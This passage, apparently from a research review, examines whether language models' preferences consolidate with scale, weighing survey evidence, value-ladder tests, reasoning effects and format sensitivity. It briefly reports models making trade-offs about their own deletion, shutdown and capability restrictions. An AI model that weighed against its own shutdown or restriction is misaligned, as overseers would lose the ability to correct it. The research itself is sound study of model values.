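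Surveys with other designs give less uniform results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues that infers preferences from behavior and finds only moderate coherence. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which varies the options step by step, finds that coherence does not rise steadily with model size. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), researchers raised the intensity of a trade-off and looked for a point where the model switched its choice. GPT-4o responded systematically in all six categories of trade-off, while its more capable successor, GPT-5, did so in only three (deletion, shutdown and capability restrictions). GPT-5 may have firmer priorities in the other three categories rather than less consistent ones, because a model that made the same choice at every intensity would also show no switch.

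## Other explanations for the survey trend

Models with higher MMLU scores give survey answers that fit a single ranking more closely. This trend would appear if a model's preferences merged, but several changes that leave its preferences as they were could also produce it. Some of the other explanations are alternatives to merging, while others are ways it could happen.

### Better reading of the question

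A model might have an orderly ranking all along and just get better at reporting it. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and reports each pair correctly with probability q, independently of the other pairs. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle:

- The model correctly puts A over B and B over C, but puts C over A. The probability is q × q × (1 − q).
- The model gets both of those pairs wrong but correctly puts A over C. The probability is (1 − q) × (1 − q) × q.

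Adding the two gives the probability of a cycle:

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)[q + (1 − q)] = q(1 − q)

Suppose a model's ranking of the options stays fixed, and it independently picks the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability q. Its choices form cycles in 25% of triples when it guesses (q = 0.5), 9% at q = 0.9, and about 1% at q = 0.99.

Researchers can get the same rise in measured consistency from one unchanged model by asking each question 20 times and counting the majority answer. Ties are split evenly in the last column.

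| Chance that one answer is correct | Cycles, one answer per pair | Cycles, majority of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% | 15% |
| 70% | 21% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Real models produce fewer cycles than the formula predicts. GPT-4o chooses the option it favors in a pair in 90.3% of its answers. At that rate, the formula predicts cycles in almost 9% of triples, but the survey's figure is about 2.5%. This is probably because models' answers vary mostly on pairs they rank closely. If a model sometimes picks a horse over a kayak and sometimes the reverse, but always picks both over a coffee mug, those three can't form a cycle.

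Some evidence suggests that smaller models make more mistakes of this kind. *Incoherent Values?* asked models to choose between better and worse versions of the same outcome. Without reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral picked the better version 90.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 99.0% of the time. If those rates held for every pair, the formula would give cycles in 8.4% of triples for Ministral and 1.0% for GPT-5.4, even if both models had the same values.

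The survey's question is also ambiguous. A commenter who reran part of the survey found that GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of choosing $30 for itself over saving someone from a terminal illness. When asked why, the model wrote that the money would bring it a tangible benefit. The commenter suspected that the model was choosing which piece of news it would rather hear, not deciding whether someone lived. Mazeika could not reproduce the choice, but confirmed that the question is about the state of the world each piece of news implies, and that it does not present the options as mutually exclusive.

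A related limitation, listed by Mazeika and colleagues, is that the survey doesn't describe the world in which the events happen, so each model fills in its own assumptions. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might put a low value on a cure. By extension, a model that changes its assumptions from question to question will contradict itself even if its values are fixed, and a more capable model may simply keep the same assumptions throughout.

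Collecting more answers per pair should remove the effect of random slips. Twenty answers already remove most of it on any pair where the model is right 70% of the time. Ranking accuracy counts majority choices, so slips probably don't explain all of its trend. The survey's checks on the number of answers cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, not the small models whose answers most need explaining. Consistent misreadings need a different test, because a model that misreads a question the same way each time will give the same wrong answer however often researchers ask.

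*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences separately from decision errors. It infers preferences from strategic games, allowing for quirks such as a bias toward repetition, and compares them with the results of 15 sets of one-shot choices. Applying such a method to several sizes of one model would show whether the larger ones make fewer errors or have different preferences.

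More capable models may give more consistent answers because they read the survey questions better, while their preferences stay the same. This explanation competes directly with the view that preferences become more consistent, but it assumes that small models already have an orderly ranking of preferences, and it doesn't explain where that ranking came from.

### Less bias toward one answer letter

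Some models favor whichever option has a particular letter. Suppose a model answers "A" on a share b of questions without weighing the options, and follows its ranking on the rest. Averaged over both orders of the options, it picks the one it ranks higher with probability 1 − b/2. If b falls from 50% to 2%, that probability rises from 75% to 99%, and the share of triples that form cycles falls from 19% to 1%.

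But the majority choice hardly changes. Even when b is 50%, the higher-ranked option wins all 10 answers in one order and about half in the other. Accuracy falls only on pairs where letter bias determines almost every answer, so a weaker bias can explain rising confidence and fewer cycles more easily than rising accuracy.

Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models. On pairs where the models were undecided, GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly toward "B". If a model picks the same letter in both orders because it is indifferent, as the researchers believe, then rarer order effects would mean that larger models have more definite preferences. The $30 question casts doubt on that interpretation. When the commenter reversed the order, GPT-4o mini chose to save the life almost every time, and it is hard to believe that the model was indifferent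 between the two options.

Letting models decline to choose tests indifference better than forcing a choice does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In concrete scenarios, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked a side, while variants of Mistral-3-8B almost never did. A model whose preferences depend on context would naturally answer "Depends", but a forced choice doesn't allow that answer.

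If larger models in one family kept choosing an option when smaller ones declined to, letter bias could not explain their decisiveness. Even then, a model can be decisive without having merged preferences.

### Shared pretraining data

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values converge because the models learn from overlapping text, just as their representations of facts do. The same text could also make each model more consistent. Most writers would agree that a fall in global poverty is better than a free coffee mug, so a network that predicts their words could learn a rough common scale of how good events are. If a model always chose the outcome that ranked higher on this scale, its preferences could not form a cycle. A larger network would learn the scale more accurately.

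On this account, models should be most consistent on topics where writers agree. *Incoherent Values?* measures strict monotonicity, the share of tests in which improving an option never makes a model less likely to choose it. Across nine models without reasoning, it averaged 68% for outcomes about life and species and 38% for outcomes about personal freedom. *Incoherent Values?* suggests that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, and argues that noise alone would have affected all topics equally. But the comparison uses only four outcomes for the first topic and three for the second.

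Mazeika and colleagues accept that convergence could be a form of training-data bias, but argue that utilities have "far more structure than simple biases" and make maximization possible. This is a good argument against the idea that a model has hundreds of unrelated slants, since those would not add up to a ranking. It doesn't work against a single scale learned from text, which would have the same structure. The results for gambles are harder to explain with such a scale, because a model has to combine it with probabilities, sometimes without being told the odds. But better arithmetic and forecasting could explain those results without any change in the model's values.

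To test whether models' preference rankings come from their training data, researchers could train models of the same size on texts that express different values. If each model's rankings matched the values in its texts, the data would be their source. The models' consistency might then depend on how much the writers of those texts agreed with one another.

Shared training data and consolidation could both help explain the trend. Ngo's argument requires broad concepts that a model can use to simplify its values, and the model would learn those concepts in pretraining. If models applied the common scale when reviewing code and comforting users as well as in surveys, pretraining would help explain how their preferences merged. But if they used the scale only when asked which state of the world they prefer, it would be another response specific to one context.

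### One character selected by post-training

A model's answers could also become more consistent because post-training makes it answer as one character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this idea and credits it to many earlier writers. During pretraining, a network learns to imitate the real people, fictional characters and AIs in its data. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. Each post-training example makes the network favor characters who would plausibly have given the response in that example.

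Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that a network can easily fit its post-training data by adapting a character it can already imitate. It can already imitate agents with many different goals, and developers train it to respond as a knowledgeable and ethical person would. Adapting one of those characters changes the network less than learning a new kind of agent from scratch.

On this account, a base model answers the survey as a mixture of characters with conflicting values, while a post-trained model answers mostly as one character. The account could also explain why consistency would rise with model size, if larger networks portray that character with fewer lapses. In one such lapse, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network had given the Assistant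 incompatible traits by combining a good knowledge of arithmetic with a habit of answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions.

If selecting a character explains the trend, consistency should rise with size much less among base models than among post-trained ones. The original survey can't test this because it lists only chat models. In *Incoherent Values?*, the base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% on strict monotonicity, and the post-trained version scored 79.5% without reasoning. The gap fits the prediction, but part of it may come from the scoring method, since the paper scored the base model from its output probabilities.

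Another experiment compares the same network before and after post-training. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model calculates the chance of rolling a seven with two dice or writes a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the network had to continue the user's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, it favored the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

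This suggests that post-training gave the network a preference that is not strictly context-bound, because it affects more than the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters and that the network has learned to predict events that go the Assistant's way. The tasks were also extreme, so the result provides little evidence about finer trade-offs, such as between honesty and kindness.

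Selecting a character could consolidate preferences if that character has the same preferences everywhere. This differs slightly from merging, because the other characters' preferences lose influence instead of becoming part of a broader preference. A network might also learn to switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine developers training a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows about the games and lies, or to switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. Alice and Bob could each be consistent even if the network's behavior depended on context.

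### A flexible model fitted to a fixed list

*Incoherent Values?* cites the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, so a good fit may mean little. The survey's fit is flexible, with two adjustable numbers for each event. But each event appears in about 36 of the fitted pairs, and the researchers tested the result on pairs they left out. On that test, a ranking fitted to random answers did no better than guessing, so flexibility can't account for GPT-4o's high accuracy. It doesn't explain the trend either, because the researchers used the same fitting method for every model.

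A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. The held-out pairs use the same question format and are new combinations of events that the fit has already ranked. Predicting them correctly shows that the ranking extends to other pairs from the list, but not whether it extends to changed events or other settings.

Averaging across settings can obscure preferences that depend on context. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to choose between a frank reply and a gentle one 10 times during code review and 10 times in conversations with distressed users. The assistant always chooses the frank reply in code review and the gentle one with distressed users. The pooled answers split 50–50, so the fit shows it as indifferent. With 15 questions from code review and 5 from the other setting, the fit would show a 75% preference for frankness. A fit with no term for the setting treats this regular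 dependence on context as noise.

The main survey keeps the setting fixed, so it doesn't mix contexts in this way. Trhlik and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a separate ranking for each setting. *Incoherent Values?* changed the events instead. It found that, for the base version of GLM-4.5, knowing how good a version of an outcome was helped predict unseen choices for 99% of outcomes, even though the model scored 10.1% on strict monotonicity. These results are compatible because a ranking can predict choices well and still contain many small reversals.

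This objection doesn't compete with consolidation. It limits what the trend can show without offering another cause for it.

### Newer models and heavier post-training

The survey's charts present the trend as an effect of scale, but they plot consistency against MMLU scores, which also rise from one generation of models to the next. The sample runs from Llama 2, released in 2023, to Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, released in 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores higher on MMLU than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Newer models have usually had different training data and more post-training, and either could make their answers more consistent.

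If generation matters more than size, a newer model should be more consistent than an older one of the same size, and models within a generation should differ little. The survey's list would allow a first check, since it includes both Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Comparing the two generations at a fixed size would show the combined effect of newer data and newer post-training, but could not separate those effects.

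*Incoherent Values?* compares just three sizes of model within one generation, GPT-5.4. With reasoning off, strict monotonicity was 25.3% for Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full model, so it didn't rise steadily with size. The paper suggests that training small models on a larger model's outputs may make them more consistent. If so, even models from the same generation may differ in more than size.

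Longer post-training, rather than size, may explain the survey trend. It could make models' preferences more consistent, or it could teach models to give steady answers to multiple-choice questions without affecting what they do elsewhere. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires tests outside the survey format.

### From survey answers to advice and action

Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, objected to the claim that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, arguing that a model's answers about states of the world need not predict its advice or actions. Järviniemi said a reader might take the claim to mean that the model would recommend such a sacrifice when advising on a military conflict, weight lives that way when comparing charities, or accept ten times the risk of workplace deaths when running a company with American employees. Researchers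 could test each interpretation by simulating the situation and varying the nationalities. The claim instead rests on curves fitted to the model's choices between two descriptions, which Järviniemi considered very little evidence for any of the three.

Another commenter added that people may pick an answer to a question they think is flawed, and that their answer may have little to do with what they would do in practice. Someone replied that such answers would not satisfy the conditions for expected utility. But the answers could be consistent within the survey and still not carry over to anything outside it. Mazeika argued that values about hypothetical events matter in any case. If a person says they hate people from some country, most of us would worry even without proof that they would harm anyone.

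Other studies give the objection some support. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), language models chose actions with uncertain outcomes, and researchers inferred preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly distinguishes the principles models state when asked general questions from the decisions they make in concrete scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several such comparisons and reports that what models state often differs from what they choose.

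Mazeika's main answer is the test with open-ended questions. Mazeika counts the replies as actions, because what a language model says is effectively what it does. But a model can name a painting to save from a fire without that preference affecting how it runs a company.

A training experiment in the same study gives a little more support. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its open-ended answers matched its top-rated option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. If training had changed the ranking but not the open-ended answers, the match should have fallen further. But the training may have barely affected how the model ranked the options in those questions.

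The researchers' other evidence is that linear probes can predict an event's value from the activations of larger models. This makes it less likely that the ranking is only a product of how the survey pairs its options. But the researchers trained the probes on values fitted to each model's answers. A small model's answers are noisier, so its probe would do worse even if its activations represented value just as clearly. To find out whether the network uses these values when it gives advice, researchers would need to change the activations that the probe uses and see whether the advice changed.

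The essays that Zhou and Ackerman collected are closer to action, and the rankings made no measurable difference to their quality. Järviniemi's three situations would go further, and would also test whether preferences consolidate. If GPT-4o had a single merged preference about whose lives matter more, it should favor the same nationality at about the same rate in its military advice, its choice of charities and its safety rules for a company.

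## Tests that change the options or the wording

A merged preference should also apply to options outside the list used to measure it. If a model would rather have a person be happy for ten minutes than receive a coffee mug, it should choose ten minutes of greater happiness over the mug at least as often. *Incoherent Values?* tests whether models do this, and its results are the main evidence against the claim that consistency rises with size.

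### How a value ladder works

The researchers took events from the survey by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. The original event and its six variants form a value ladder. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 for which it picked the better of two versions at least 95% of the time, put all seven in the right order, and did not find most of the steps clearly flawed.

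For each of the 100 ladders, each model compared all seven versions with the same 30 unrelated events, such as saving one alligator from death. It answered each pair 20 times, 10 in each order. The seven results against one event form a curve, so each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The strict monotonicity score is the share of curves that pass.

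The table uses the happiness ladder from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*. The passing curve is the paper's example of a rising curve, converted to counts out of 20. The failing curve differs from it at one step.

| Step | What a person feels for ten minutes | Passing curve | Failing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness | 7 | 7 |
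| 4 | Happiness (the original event) | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness | 13 | 9 |
| 6 | As much happiness as ever before | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | More happiness than ever before | 18 | 18 |

A single reversal counts as a failure. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese model with an optional reasoning mode, failed on this ladder when the alternative was the alligator. It chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

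*Incoherent Values?* describes such failures as intransitive preferences, but only some of them are. Suppose a model picks one version over the alligator in 16 of 20 answers and a better version in 14 of 20. The curve fails because it drops from 80% to 70%, but the model still usually picks both versions over the alligator, so its majority choices contain no cycle. A cycle requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it. The model has instead broken strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition on percentages that models also break in ordinary surveys.

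### Scores by model

When both options came from the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. A curve could fall at any of six steps, so a chance of reversal of about 8% at each step would produce this pass rate.

| Model | Better version chosen, no reasoning | Better version chosen, reasoning | Curves passing, no reasoning | Curves passing, reasoning |
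|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 98.5% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 99.2% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 99.0% | 99.4% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 94.2% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% | 97.5% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | – | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 90.8% | – | 58.2% | – |
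| Mistral Small | – | 98.9% | – | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 base | – | – | 10.1% | – |

Larger GPT-5.4 models pick the better of two versions more often, but their curves don't pass more often with each increase in size. Mini's curves pass more often than Standard's, both with and without reasoning. Ministral picks the better version less often than Standard does without reasoning, but more of its curves pass.

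One explanation is that the difference between two versions of the same event is easy to see when they are side by side. When the model compares an event with an alligator, it sees only one version and has to place it on a scale that also covers alligators. A model could compare the two versions with only a rough scale of this kind, or none at all.

Despite the reversals, the overall pattern is clear. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in a model's seven results. Knowing which step an option came from also improved predictions of unseen choices on 95.1% of ladders. Zhou and Ackerman could predict 94.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's choices in a standard survey from a single ranking, but without reasoning, Mini fails on almost half its ladder curves.

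### Differences between topics

The gap between topics is wider with reasoning than without it. The average score for life and species rises from 68% to 89%, while the averages for religion and personal freedom stay at about 40%. The averages with and without reasoning cover partly different models, but the gap also widened for GPT-5.4 Standard, whose score rose from 56% to 90% on life and species and from 7% to 10% on religion.

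The researchers argue that models are reproducing disagreements in their training text. That would fit a set of context-bound preferences, since a model could have learned a clear scale for saving lives and several conflicting reactions to religious change. However, the religion category contains only one ladder. Its 30 curves per model all use the same seven sentences, so one badly written step would lower every model's score. The other two categories are also small, while 29 of the 100 ladders concern US politics. The differences between topics are large enough to deserve a follow-up, but these numbers can't show which topics cause them.

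### What the strict score rewards

A flat curve passes the test. If a model always saves the alligator, all seven of its results are 0 out of 20, so the curve never falls. This may be reasonable, since no amount of happiness in ten minutes has to be worth an animal's life. But a flat curve doesn't show whether the model prefers more happiness to less.

Opus 4.6 has the highest score and also the flattest curves on average. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed, but only 58.0% had a statistically reliable upward trend, so at least 22.1% passed without one. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, 79.5% passed and 79.1% had a reliable upward trend, so its similar score may include few flat curves. The comparison between these two models depends heavily on how one counts flat curves.

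A model can also score higher by being more decisive, even if it ignores the ladders. A model that always chose the unrelated event would pass every curve, while one that tossed a fair coin for every answer would pass only about 0.2% of them, because its seven counts would almost never fall in order by chance.

Flat curves probably don't explain why GPT-5.4 Mini beats Standard. When the researchers shuffled the step labels, they could predict a model's choices only from which unrelated event it saw. When the models answered without reasoning, these predictions were most accurate for Standard, then Mini, then Nano. This suggests that the unrelated event determines more of the larger models' choices. That should make their curves flatter and the test easier to pass, but Standard still scored below Mini.

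The ladders themselves may cause some failures. In one part of the audit, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine of the 146 ladders passed outright, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 did not pass this check outright. In every ladder, the fourth step is an event from the original survey, while a model wrote the other six, with some human revisions. On the happiness ladder, the original event is one plain sentence, and the steps next to it are longer and more detailed. A model that responded to detail could produce the dip between steps 3 and 4 without any conflict in its values.

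Models agree with the intended order when they compare two versions directly, so ambiguous steps can't easily explain every failure. But a model forced to choose may detect a difference too small to affect its other choices. The paper defines a count of statistically significant violations to separate small dips from real reversals, but its results tables don't include it.

Within GPT-5.4, the largest of the three models is not the most consistent under small changes to the options. The models are product tiers that may differ in training as well as size, so this result doesn't show what would happen if only size changed. It still counts against the claim that coherence always rises with scale.

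### Base and post-trained models

Much of the gap between GLM-4.5 Hybrid and the GLM-4.5 base model could come from how the researchers scored them. They asked Hybrid, the post-trained model, for 20 answers to each question at temperature 0, but read the base model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

Suppose both models had the same underlying probabilities of choosing the ladder option across the seven steps: 55%, 58%, 57%, 62%, 66%, 70% and 75%. The base model would fail because of the drop from 58% to 57%. The post-trained model would pass because, at temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer. It would choose the ladder option every time at all seven steps, and the test counts ties between steps as passing.

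The base model's other results suggest that this happened often. A curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 96.4% of the variation in its results, the second-highest figure among the 16 configurations. It has a reliable upward trend in 87.4% of its curves, also the second-highest. One appendix describes its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which would mean it favored the worse versions. That is hard to reconcile with the 87.4%, because the trend test counts only rises.

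The 10.1% score is weak evidence that post-training selects one character from many, though the slides for *Incoherent Values?* present it as strong support. A fair comparison would score both versions from their probabilities and ignore dips below a fixed size.

Even then, a base model might do badly because it has not learned to answer such questions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) checked for this by including texts made of shuffled words among those that models judged against written criteria. The researchers concluded that base models of the sizes they tested could not do the task. The gap between a base model and its post-trained version therefore combined learning how to judge with any changes post-training had made to the model's knowledge, so the researchers did not treat it as an effect of post-training on preferences.

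Post-training does change what models favor. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on conflicts between following a culture's norms and allowing for a person's own preferences. Post-training moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen toward personal preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norms. So if post-training merges preferences, the resulting preferences differ between developers.

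### Reasoning

Turning on reasoning raised the share of passing curves by 32.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard. Nano with reasoning scored about the same as Standard with reasoning, and well above Standard without it. *Incoherent Values?* concludes that reasoning matters more than scale.

The effect was much smaller for Opus 4.6 (4.1 points) and Nemotron (2.1 points) than for GPT-5.4, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell by 8.8 points. Opus, Nemotron and GLM also became slightly worse at picking the better of two versions. The researchers used a different prompt for reasoning, which told the model to take its time, so the instructions changed along with the mode.

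Some of the gain for GPT-5.4 could come from flatter curves, since all three models had fewer reliable upward trends when they used reasoning. But predictions based on ladder steps also became more accurate for all three, most of all for Nano, so reasoning seems to have made their choices more orderly as well as more decisive.

This partly fits Ruthenis's expectation that merging happens while a model thinks, with its weights unchanged. However, the models answered each question separately, without seeing their other choices, so they had no conflict to resolve. A simpler explanation is that reasoning helped the models judge each option more accurately. The researchers similarly suggest that reasoning brings out a structure the model already has, and they point out that gains were smallest on the topics where models were least consistent.

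Other experiments with reasoning also give mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain themselves before choosing. Their choices generally became more deterministic, but in three models a bias toward the option in one position also grew. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the paper's scale. In Qwen 3, the bias reversed direction and grew stronger. A model's choices can therefore become more repeatable partly because it favors one position more strongly.

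*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with and without reasoning. One test used 10 scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in demographic details. With reasoning, the number of scenarios that received conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Reasoning helped the models that had the most conflicts, but only by one or two scenarios each.

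### Changes to the wording and the answer format

When the researchers only paraphrased a scenario, each of these five models gave both versions the same verdict in at least 9 of 10 pairs, with or without reasoning. Changing the form of the answer can have a larger effect.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

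The researchers also had the models rate cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Telling a model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its ratings of the same letters on some dimensions. Asking for an explanation before the rating caused the largest shift, which was in the choice between letters written with a long-term and a short-term outlook.

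Khan and colleagues also tested the claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. When they offered a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favored some of 11 countries over others, as it had in the original survey. When they added a middle option for no preference, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

GPT-4o's ranking from the forced choices may reflect a slight leaning that matters only when it can't decline to choose. If so, the survey exaggerates a near-tie. GPT-4o may instead have learned to call all lives equal whenever a question allows it and to follow some other preference when it doesn't, which would mean the preference depends on the answer format. Models differed widely in how often they gave neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*, so a forced choice probably distorts some models' results more than others'.

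Researchers disagree about which way forced choices distort answers. *GYROval* (2026) reviews one study in which answers became close to random after correction for order and label effects, and another in which cultural effects grew stronger once models could answer freely. A third found that forced-choice and free answers agreed reasonably well.

Newer work still finds that format affects results. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models and found that, for 42% of the usable model-question pairs, variation due to the test was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model on a cultural map by as much as the distance between some countries.

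These studies show that an elicited preference can depend on the format used to elicit it, but they don't follow one model family across sizes. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) compares a small and a large model from each of four developers. It uses 200 films, of which 80 are critically acclaimed but not major commercial hits, 80 are hits without that acclaim, and 40 are both. Each model made 20,000 choices between two films.

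All eight models favored the acclaimed films over the hits, and the larger model in each pair did so more often. GPT-5.4 chose the acclaimed film 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano 70.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 77.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 65.6%.

This could mean that larger models have a broader preference for acclaim, or just that they know more about obscure films. To check, Jee and Shaw looked at films that were both acclaimed and popular, which even a small model should know. For OpenAI and Mistral, the larger model favored these over the ordinary hits by about the same margin as the smaller one did, which fits the second explanation. For Anthropic and Alibaba, the larger model favored them by a wider margin, so knowledge of obscure films probably doesn't fully explain the result.

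The study changed the wording only for the four larger models. Asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste gave similar rankings, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a very different ranking, which correlated with the others at only 0.26 to 0.31.

That difference need not be an inconsistency. A critic who loves slow films from the 1950s can sensibly recommend something else to a stranger, because the question is now what other people will enjoy. The taste held across the three similar wordings, but the fourth shows that it does not control every choice about films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed cycles, well below the 25% expected from coin flips, so choices made in answer to the same question were largely consistent with one another.

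### One trade-off in several settings

A closer test of consolidation keeps the choice fixed and changes the context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam. The models included four sizes of Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. Before the choice, the user mentioned some context for the purchase, such as replacing a worn-out item or buying a small treat.

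On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often when the context suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Some of these contexts give the model a good reason to change its answer, such as a user saying they want to avoid overpaying. The contrast between a gift card and a checking account gives it less reason, because the user keeps any unspent money in both cases. This contrast had the smallest effect of the five types, but the gift card still raised the share of premium choices by 36%.

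Larger models were not reliably less affected by context. The effect of size varied by model family, and context still had a large influence on frontier models. When Sun and colleagues turned on reasoning in the four Qwen models, context sometimes mattered more. Their test is one of the few that present the same trade-off in several settings to several sizes of model from one family. It found no general movement toward a single exchange rate between price and quality.

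Within each setting, the models chose the premium product less often as its price rose and more often as its quality rose. The setting affected their choices more when the options were otherwise close than when one product was clearly better. A model can therefore respond to price and quality in an orderly way while the setting changes how low the price or how high the quality must be before it chooses the premium product.

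The same pattern appears when models move from general questions to specific conflicts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models gave relatively more weight to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by. The questionnaire describes values one at a time, so the dilemmas may reveal priorities that it doesn't measure, but the two methods would still produce different rankings of the models' values.

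Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, also kept the ethical theory fixed. They prompted three models to apply one theory, such as utilitarianism, to three versions of a dilemma, such as truth against consequences. They translated the replies into formal logic, partly with another language model, and checked them for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst case. The study can't show a trend with size because it tested only three different models, of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

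Trhlik and colleagues tested two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. When the task changed, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, an outcome moved on average by 2.7 places in the smaller model's ranking and by 1.5 places in the larger model's. For the tenth of outcome pairs whose exchange rates varied most, the highest rate was at least 21 times the lowest in the smaller model and at least 5 times the lowest in the larger one. For a typical pair, however, the rates varied slightly more in the larger model, by a factor of 2.2 compared with 1.7.

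The larger model's outcomes moved less, which is consistent with consolidation, but less noise in its answers could also explain this. The significance tests suggest that less noise is at least part of the explanation, because 60% of the larger model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings, compared with 44% for the smaller model. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, so their training may account for some of the difference.

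## Repeated sampling and whether errors are systematic or random

A model can answer differently even when the wording, the options and the setting stay the same. In 2023, machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that this fits a general pattern in which more intelligent agents behave less coherently. In a test of this "hot mess theory", volunteers with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

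The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. They were asked to consider whether an entity seems to pursue one fixed utility function, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself, and they may have weighed these differently. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may see incoherence in plans they don't understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less coherent because we understand fewer of its actions. The survey is weak evidence about how agents behave, but it led to experiments that measure behavior directly.

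### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by repeating the same mistake or by making different ones. Their method gives a model the same question many times and divides its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

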